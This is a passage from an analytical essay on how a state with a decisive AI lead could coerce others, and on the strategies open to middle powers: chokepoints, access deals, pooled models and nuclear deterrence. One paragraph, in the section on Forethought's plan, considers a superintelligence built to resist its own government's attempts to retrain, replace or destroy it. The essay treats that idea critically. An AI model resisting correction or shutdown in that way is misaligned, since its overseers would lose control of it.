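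The same reasoning suggests that allies are easier to coerce than enemies. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Daniel Drezner argues that a state expecting many future conflicts with its opponent won't want to concede anything that could be used against it later. Allies expect fewer conflicts and so concede more. If a leader threatened its allies too often, they would come to expect more conflict and concede less, as enemies do.

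### How often threats have worked

Sechser also collected 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state threatened to use military force unless another changed its behaviour. About 41 per cent of the threats succeeded, a poor record given that the states making them were usually much stronger than their targets.

Nuclear weapons don't seem to have made threats more successful. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used the same cases with a stricter definition of success. Threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for other states. Other differences between the cases could explain the gap, but after allowing for such differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann still found no sign that nuclear weapons gave an advantage.

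Some scholars think nuclear weapons help a state protect what it has but are poorly suited to taking what it wants. Destroying a disputed city doesn't help a state that hopes to own it, and a nuclear attack over a modest demand would turn the world against the attacker. The target knows this, so it discounts the threat. The United States gained little from its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 for much the same reasons.

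Several scholars disagree. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, in *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), found that nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail in crises against states without nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) used 52 observations from crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. Both studies count successful defenses as well as successful demands, so they don't directly contradict Sechser and Fuhrmann. Kroenig's sample is also small, and several of its observations come from the same crises.

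A more serious problem is that all these datasets leave out cases in which a state gives way before it is threatened, as when a weak state sees what a nuclear-armed neighbour wants and quietly does it. The recorded threats are therefore mostly against targets that had already shown they didn't want to give way. The figure of 41 per cent probably understates the power of strong states, though nobody can say by how much.

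Cutting a country off from AI resembles a trade sanction more than an invasion, so the record of sanctions may be a better guide. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, judged that sanctions at least partly succeeded in 34 per cent of 204 cases. Robert Pape had re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition. He accepted only five and rejected the rest, mostly because he thought force or something else had decided the outcome. The record of sanctions is also missing cases, because a threat that works makes the sanction itself unnecessary.

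### What a decisive lead would change

The states that made these threats all faced some limit, so their targets could look for other suppliers, wait until the pressure became too hard to sustain, or fight. A decisive lead would remove or weaken most of these options.

| Means | What limits it now | With a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding AI | Chinese and open models are only months behind | No substitute would exist if the leader had stopped every rival project |
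| Cyber disruption | The victim repairs the damage and closes the gap | The leader could repeat it cheaply, perhaps faster than the victim could recover |
| Influence operations | Other countries' models and media contradict them | The leader's models might be the only advanced ones left |
| Economic weight | Tariffs and embargoes also hurt the state that imposes them | The leader might need little from anyone else |

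The first row matters most for the plan to end the race. The frontier premium is fairly small because several companies in two countries compete. A leader that shut down every rival project to protect the world from dangerous AI would also leave its customers with no alternative supplier, whether or not it wanted power over them.

Goliath's curse might also weaken. Refusing a demand in order to discourage later ones makes sense only if refusal would discourage them. Let F be the loss the target expects from later demands, and r the share of that loss it could prevent by refusing now. The target gives in if x + rF is less than pL. In the earlier example F was 4 and r was 1, so the target compared 6 with 5 and refused.

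Suppose the threat now comes from a state with a decisive lead. Punishment is certain, so pL is 10. Later demands may be much worse, so F is 20, but refusing would prevent only a tenth of that loss, because the leader would lose almost nothing in another confrontation. Refusing would therefore save the target 2 now and 2 later, a total of 4, which is less than the 10 it would lose to punishment, so it gives in. It expects to lose 22 over time, but resisting would be worse.

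However, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues in *Cheap Threats* (2016) that American threats often fail against weak states because modern American methods of war put few American lives at risk. A threat that would require little American sacrifice is weak evidence of how much the United States cares, so the target expects the United States to give up first. This probably explains some failures, but it wouldn't apply to a leader that could keep up the punishment indefinitely without any sacrifice, because the target couldn't outlast it.

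The target must also believe that obeying will spare it, because it gains less from obeying if the leader might punish it anyway. In the example with x at 2 and L at 10, and ignoring later demands, obeying is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of punishment by more than 20 percentage points. A leader that loses nothing by hurting others lacks one reason to stop once it gets what it wants, so its threats would be easy to believe but its promises to stop would not.

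The target of a deniable threat can't comply unless it knows what the threatener wants, and it can't learn that from a power cut with no message attached. But the leader could explain the demand privately and deny everything in public. The target could then give way without humiliation, and the leader wouldn't alarm everyone else. Deniability would also make mistakes more likely. A government might blame the leader for an ordinary fault in its power grid, or obey a criminal gang pretending to speak for the leader. If it thought a message had only a 20 per cent chance of being real, the original threat of a 50 per cent chance of losing 10 would amount to an expected loss of only 1, and it would ignore a demand to give up 2.

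Coercion would be hardest to recognise where the leader made no threat and governments avoided annoying it anyway. If a government quietly dropped a planned tax on foreign technology companies, other countries could hardly tell whether it did so for fear of losing access to the leader's AI, or even whether it had ever wanted the tax.

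## What states outside the race can do

Governments that want to avoid this kind of quiet obedience have several options, most of which work best before the leader is far ahead.

### Balancing, joining or hedging

International relations theory describes three responses to a state that is becoming much stronger than the rest. Other states may balance against it by arming themselves or forming alliances. They may bandwagon, siding with it in return for protection. Or they may hedge by staying on good terms with several powers and putting off choosing a side. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states usually balance against the state that threatens them most, which may not be the strongest. He thought weak states were more likely than strong ones to side with the threatening power, particularly if they had no useful allies.

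If this theory is right, Russia will lean towards China, most American allies will stay with the United States because they fear Russia or China more, and India and the Gulf states will hedge. The allies have behaved roughly as predicted. Many of them joined Pax Silica while the United States was still withholding Anthropic's models. But as the German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* observes, they are also looking for ways to reduce American leverage over their military decisions, partly by investing in their own arms industries.

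Whether a state can keep hedging depends on how the two leading states treat AI. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Anton Leicht, 2025) describes three possible scenarios. If both leading states treat AI as a weapon and share it only with trusted partners, a middle power has to pick a patron. If both treat it more like oil, a country with something to sell can buy from either. In the third and hardest scenario, the United States restricts the best models while China spreads cheaper ones, and a country that chose the cheaper models might later need the restricted ones for its security. The events of June 2026 looked most like this third scenario.

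Balancing against a leader in AI could also take too long. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that if the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, the leader's advantage can only grow. If all the other states together start out four times as strong as the leader, and the leader's relative strength doubles every year, it catches up with them in two years. If its strength doubles every three months, it catches up in six months. The European Union, which didn't have to form a coalition first, needed more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law.

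### Buying access

The quickest option is a deal for access to the best models. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht suggests offering data centres in exchange. American developers are short of sites and electricity, so a country that provides both can ask for guaranteed use of the models run there. The US government would find it awkward to break such a deal, because American companies would lose computing power they had already paid for.

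The United Arab Emirates made a bargain of this kind in 2025, when it became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the data-centre programme led by OpenAI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes the Emirates as a valued partner that negotiated from strength because it had money and energy to offer. Most countries have less of both. An aligned state may also have to accept its patron's rules and lose access to the other side's technology. Iranian strikes have since shown that the Emirates' data centres make it a target.

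Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects that tying European industry to American laboratories would only increase their control over it. This is a fair warning about long contracts, since a factory that has rebuilt its production around one supplier's model can't easily leave. But refusing American models also carries risks. Leicht expects companies without the best AI to lose business to foreign competitors that have it, forcing their governments to protect one industry after another.

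### Holding a chokepoint

A state that controls a chokepoint has something to withhold in return. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands didn't plan this as an AI strategy, and few countries could copy it in time. Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC, for example, has been operating since 1987. Chatham House advises governments to concentrate on one or two specialities and to block foreign takeovers of important companies. Britain let Google buy DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, and Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss.

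Leicht also sees leverage for allies in the factories, robots and laboratories that turn a model's ideas into products. He compares AI to a multiplier on industrial output. Suppose American industry produces 100, an ally's produces 40, and AI triples both. Together they would produce 420, and the United States would need a multiplier of 4.2 to match that alone. Leicht wants allies to bargain early because he expects the terms to get worse as AI becomes more important.

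Using a chokepoint invites retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of the company's chips, and carmakers on several continents soon ran short of them. The Dutch suspended their order in November. Washington could put similar pressure on ASML, whose light sources come from a subsidiary in San Diego.

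A threat to cut off supplies also encourages the customer to find a substitute. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips after training runs on Huawei's failed. Less than a year later, though, Meituan managed without Nvidia's chips. ASML's machines are harder to replace, but Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype substitute that hadn't yet produced working chips.

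A chokepoint can also be too far up the supply chain to matter in a fast race. If ASML stopped selling chipmaking machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they had, and data centres could keep using their chips. A cut-off that took two years to slow the leader would come too late if the leader needed only one more year. South Korea's memory chips would give quicker leverage, because every new AI chip needs them.

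### Building models at home or together

A state with its own model doesn't need anybody's permission to use it, but a model near the frontier is expensive. Leicht told the interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 that a group of allied democracies (the European countries, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea) could build one for about $500 billion over four years. That is about a third of one per cent of their combined national income each year, or roughly a tenth of what NATO members have promised to spend on core defence. He expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would make it $600 billion by now.

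Money is probably a smaller problem than reliance on the United States. The project would need around three million of Nvidia's advanced chips, which Washington could refuse to export. Its engineers would also want American coding agents, at least until they had built their own. The United States could retaliate with tariffs or by withholding intelligence about Ukraine. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen, but he calls it the only sure protection if the frontier matters as much as some people fear.

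National models are cheaper but fall well short of the frontier. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, classify neither France's Mistral nor Canada's Cohere as a frontier developer, because neither is estimated to have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Californian law. Independence is also hard to define. In January 2026, South Korea eliminated Naver, one of its biggest technology companies, from its competition to build a national model, partly because Naver's entry reused a component from Alibaba.

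*The great AI game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, concludes that almost every state can choose only between forms of "managed dependency". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* recommends competing on how well a country uses AI in its government and economy. That is good economic advice, but the more a country relies on foreign AI, the more it loses if the supplier cuts it off. A modest national model is still worth having as a backup because it can keep a tax office running, even if it can't match the leader's cyber capabilities.

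### Protecting critical systems

Spare capacity weakens threats. In the earlier example, a government gave up 2 to avoid a 50 per cent chance of losing 10. If backups cut the possible loss from 10 to 3, its expected loss from refusing falls to 1.5, which is less than the 2 it would give up by complying, so it can refuse.

A government can take fairly mundane measures, such as keeping copies of its records at home, making suppliers use compatible formats, signing a reserve contract with a second supplier and rehearsing how to run hospitals without the usual software. In 2025, the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package after the United States imposed sanctions on its prosecutor. Such changes cost money every year and often mean using a worse product.

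Small countries can share some of the work of defending against cyberattacks. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger together. A government that spots an attack can warn the others before it spreads.

### Pressing for limits

States outside the race would gain a lot from an agreement between the United States and China, but have few ways of bringing one about. Their best means of influence is control over who can sell in their markets. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to assessing and reducing severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. A developer can't easily make a model safer for Europeans only, so people elsewhere may also benefit.

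Few other governments have rules with similar force. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost all evaluation bodies could study models but had no power to act on their findings. Governments could fix much of this without waiting for a treaty. They would then have trained staff and working institutions to contribute to an inspection system.

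This option risks American anger and slower access to new models. A country that bans a model for failing a test also loses the use of it. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, adds that private companies, rather than states, are writing the rules of the AI era. These companies can agree to limits without asking the governments affected, as OpenAI and Anthropic may be starting to do. But even voluntary limits need to be checked by someone other than the companies that set them, and laboratories in third states could help.

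### Asking for AI that refuses to attack

Third states could also ask the leader to build its AI to refuse to attack them. In return, they could offer chips, bases, energy or a promise not to side with its rival. They would have to make this deal while the leader still needed something from them.

No government appears to have made this demand publicly. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is discouraging, because a government that won't let its own supplier rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance is unlikely to accept limits from a small foreign state. States outside the race could start more modestly by asking the leader which rules its military models follow and whether those rules include international law.

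### Seeking or sharing a nuclear deterrent

A nuclear arsenal protects a state from conquest more reliably than any contract. A country without one can rely on an ally's, build its own, or practise nuclear hedging, which means keeping the ability to build a bomb quickly without building one.

Sharing a nuclear deterrent became more attractive in 2025. In July, Britain and France declared that they would coordinate their nuclear forces and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. In September, Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan. Pakistan's defence minister suggested that the pact covered nuclear weapons, then backed away from the claim. Such vague commitments are easy to make, but they may not convince an attacker. Britain also relies on missiles from a stock it shares with the United States, which would be a problem if the United States were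 the state it needed to deter.

Building a new nuclear arsenal is much more dangerous. It would take years and put almost any state that tried in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it could provoke an attack like the one Iran suffered in June 2025. Even hedging can provoke an attack if neighbours think a state is about to build a bomb.

A state that already has a nuclear arsenal would also need to keep improving it as the leader advances. France has four missile submarines and normally keeps at least one at sea. If an attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each submarine on patrol, at least one would survive 10 per cent of the time with one at sea and 27 per cent with three. More patrols help, but making each submarine harder to find helps more. If the attacker's chance fell to 50 per cent, a single submarine would survive half the time, and at least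 one of three would survive 88 per cent of the time.

The options differ in how long they last and how they affect the leader's rivals.

| Option | Once the lead is decisive | Effect on the risk of preventive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access by contract or alliance | Mostly fails, because the leader can cancel the deal and needs little in return | Raises it somewhat if allied money and electricity speed the leader up |
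| Chokepoint | Fades as the leader stockpiles chips or invents substitutes | Lowers it if the holder slows both sides, but raises it if the holder supplies only one |
| National or pooled models | Fails if the leader shuts down every other advanced project | Raises it, because there is another project to fear |
| Protected systems | Helps against ordinary pressure, but probably not against a superintelligence | Little effect, since backups threaten nobody |
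| Agreed limits | Too late, unless they are already in force | Lowers it most, while inspections work |
| AI that refuses to attack | Could still work if developers built it in earlier and the leader can't remove it | Lowers it if the refusal also protects rivals and they believe in it |
| Nuclear deterrent | Fails if the leader can disarm nuclear powers | Little effect for an old arsenal, but a new programme invites an attack on its owner |

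### Four scenarios and three states

The best choice also depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues sort the possibilities by the speed of frontier progress and by the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. They call fast progress with a large gap "Chokepoint World" and fast progress with a small gap "Transform or Die". Slow progress is "Tiered Access" if the gap is large and "Adopt for Advantage" if it is small. They think chokepoints are valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most.

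The table applies these scenarios to the Netherlands, to France and to Kenya, which depends on foreign AI but has plenty of geothermal power.

| Scenario | Netherlands | France | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Trade ASML's machines for guaranteed access immediately | Bargain through the EU, and keep its submarines hard to find | Offer energy and sites for access, with a Chinese supplier in reserve |
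| Transform or Die | Expand ASML, since everyone will want more chips | Run its own near-frontier models and help workers change jobs quickly | Adopt free models fast, and guard against criminals who have them too |
| Tiered Access | Use its alliances to get into the top tier | Lead a pooled model, since there is time to build one | Buy from several suppliers and bargain jointly with its neighbours |
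| Adopt for Advantage | Spread AI through its ports, farms and factories | Do the same in industry and public services, without a frontier project | Spend on electricity, internet connections and skills |

The Netherlands has the most bargaining power in a Chokepoint World, but also the least time to use it. France's nuclear weapons deter an invasion in all four scenarios unless the leader can disarm France. They don't help France get AI, because nobody would believe a threat to use them over a cancelled software licence. France therefore needs a second source of leverage, and the EU's market is the largest one available.

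Kenya's position changes most. If cheap models stay close to the best ones, Kenya can choose among suppliers, and Dhanani (2026) finds in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that China, India and the Gulf states are giving such countries new options. Schwab and colleagues count Kenya's draft rules for AI providers among the most demanding they examined. In a Chokepoint World, however, a provider could leave a market as small as Kenya's. Kenya might then have to accept whatever China offered, and Leicht warns in *The Awareness Gap* that countries that wait too long could be locked into Chinese infrastructure.

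Progress is currently fast and the gap is about seven months, which puts the world somewhere between Chokepoint World and Transform or Die. A government has to act before it knows which it will be. Backups and a second supplier are useful in both, but $600 billion spent on building a model would be largely wasted if free models turned out nearly as good.

### Forethought's two-stage plan

The research organisation Forethought has combined several of these options into a plan for Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The plan assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence, which could leave the United States producing, say, 99 per cent of the world's output. But the United States can't be sure of beating China without its allies, so they should demand something in return for their help.

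In the first stage, the allies would try to stay rich and well armed while AI improved rapidly. They would insist on buying frontier AI on the same terms as American companies. They would also host data centres, invest in the developers, and build factories, robots and batteries. Countries with nuclear weapons would keep their second-strike capability. If Washington still refused access, the allies would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

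Access to AI might be enough by itself to keep these states prosperous, because AI has to be combined with factories, workers and expertise, most of which are outside the United States. If AI developers kept 20 per cent of the gains and 70 per cent of the rest arose abroad, other countries would receive 56 per cent of the total. If the developers kept 80 per cent, other countries would receive only 14 per cent.

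The second stage is insurance in case the first fails. The allies would demand that superintelligence refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty, though the United States could still grow far richer than its allies. Forethought acknowledges that this would be difficult, because a binding refusal would have to survive American attempts to retrain the system, replace it or destroy its data centres. The United States would therefore have to hand permanent power to an AI. Few Americans would agree to that, and Katzke and Futerman's warnings about loss of control give them good reason not to.

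The plan's threat to side with China is also hard to believe. Japan and South Korea host American troops because they fear China or its North Korean ally, and Taiwan could hardly ask Beijing for protection. A threat to sell to both sides would be more credible, but carrying it out would narrow the American lead and leave less time for safety work.

Another proposal is for allies to hold "kill switches" on American data centres, to use if Washington cut them off. This resembles the deposit that Patell and Guest suggest but is much riskier. Several foreign governments could cripple the American economy, and any of them might do so by mistake. The United States would also have a strong reason to remove the switches secretly once it could.

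The first stage still makes sense without these two threats. Forethought also thinks that stronger middle powers might press for a slowdown and would make the world less dependent on the survival of American democracy. It accepts that a world with more powerful states could be more prone to war, and that drawing these governments' attention to AI might lead them to speed up its development.

### Whether they can act together

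Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, but that together they can preserve a meaningful choice between the two. For example, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could jointly warn that if any one of them were threatened with being cut off from AI, all three might withhold their chip supplies.

Gideon Rachman is more doubtful in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). He wrote after the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen, a summit he called "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling". He thinks smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. A country that relies on American troops, Chinese minerals and foreign AI has to expect retaliation through whichever it needs most.

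The leader can also respond to a coalition by offering each member a private deal. If ten states each have a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is about 35 per cent. For three states it is 73 per cent. This favours small groups, which the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge also recommends, as long as the members hold something the leader needs. Controlling such a chokepoint would give a coalition more influence than having many more members.

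Rachman is right about dependence, and a coalition won't remove it. But retaliation also hurts the leader, at least until it can replace what its allies supply. Until then, middle powers can probably win modest concessions, such as notice before a cut-off or a place on an approved list. They are much less likely to stop either superpower from racing.

### Signs that a strategy is failing

A government should decide in advance what would make it change strategy, because each of these strategies can appear to work for years after it has stopped working. Some of the warning signs are public.

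- The wait for new American models gets longer. A delay of two weeks is an inconvenience, but one of six months would mean that the country was defending itself with outdated tools.
- A supplier adds a clause that lets it suspend service on its government's orders, or refuses to remove one.
- The customers of a chokepoint start stockpiling, or a competing machine begins to produce chips in quantity.
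- Partners sign separate deals. Ian Bremmer (2026), who heads the consultancy Eurasia Group, warns that once the two superpowers have locked in bilateral arrangements, others will find it much harder to check them.
- The estimated price of a pooled model rises faster than the money its members have committed.
- Hospitals or tax offices fail an exercise in which they have to work for a week without foreign AI.
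- The leader stops publishing the rules its models follow, or exempts its military from them.
- A nuclear-armed state learns that someone has been tracking its submarines.
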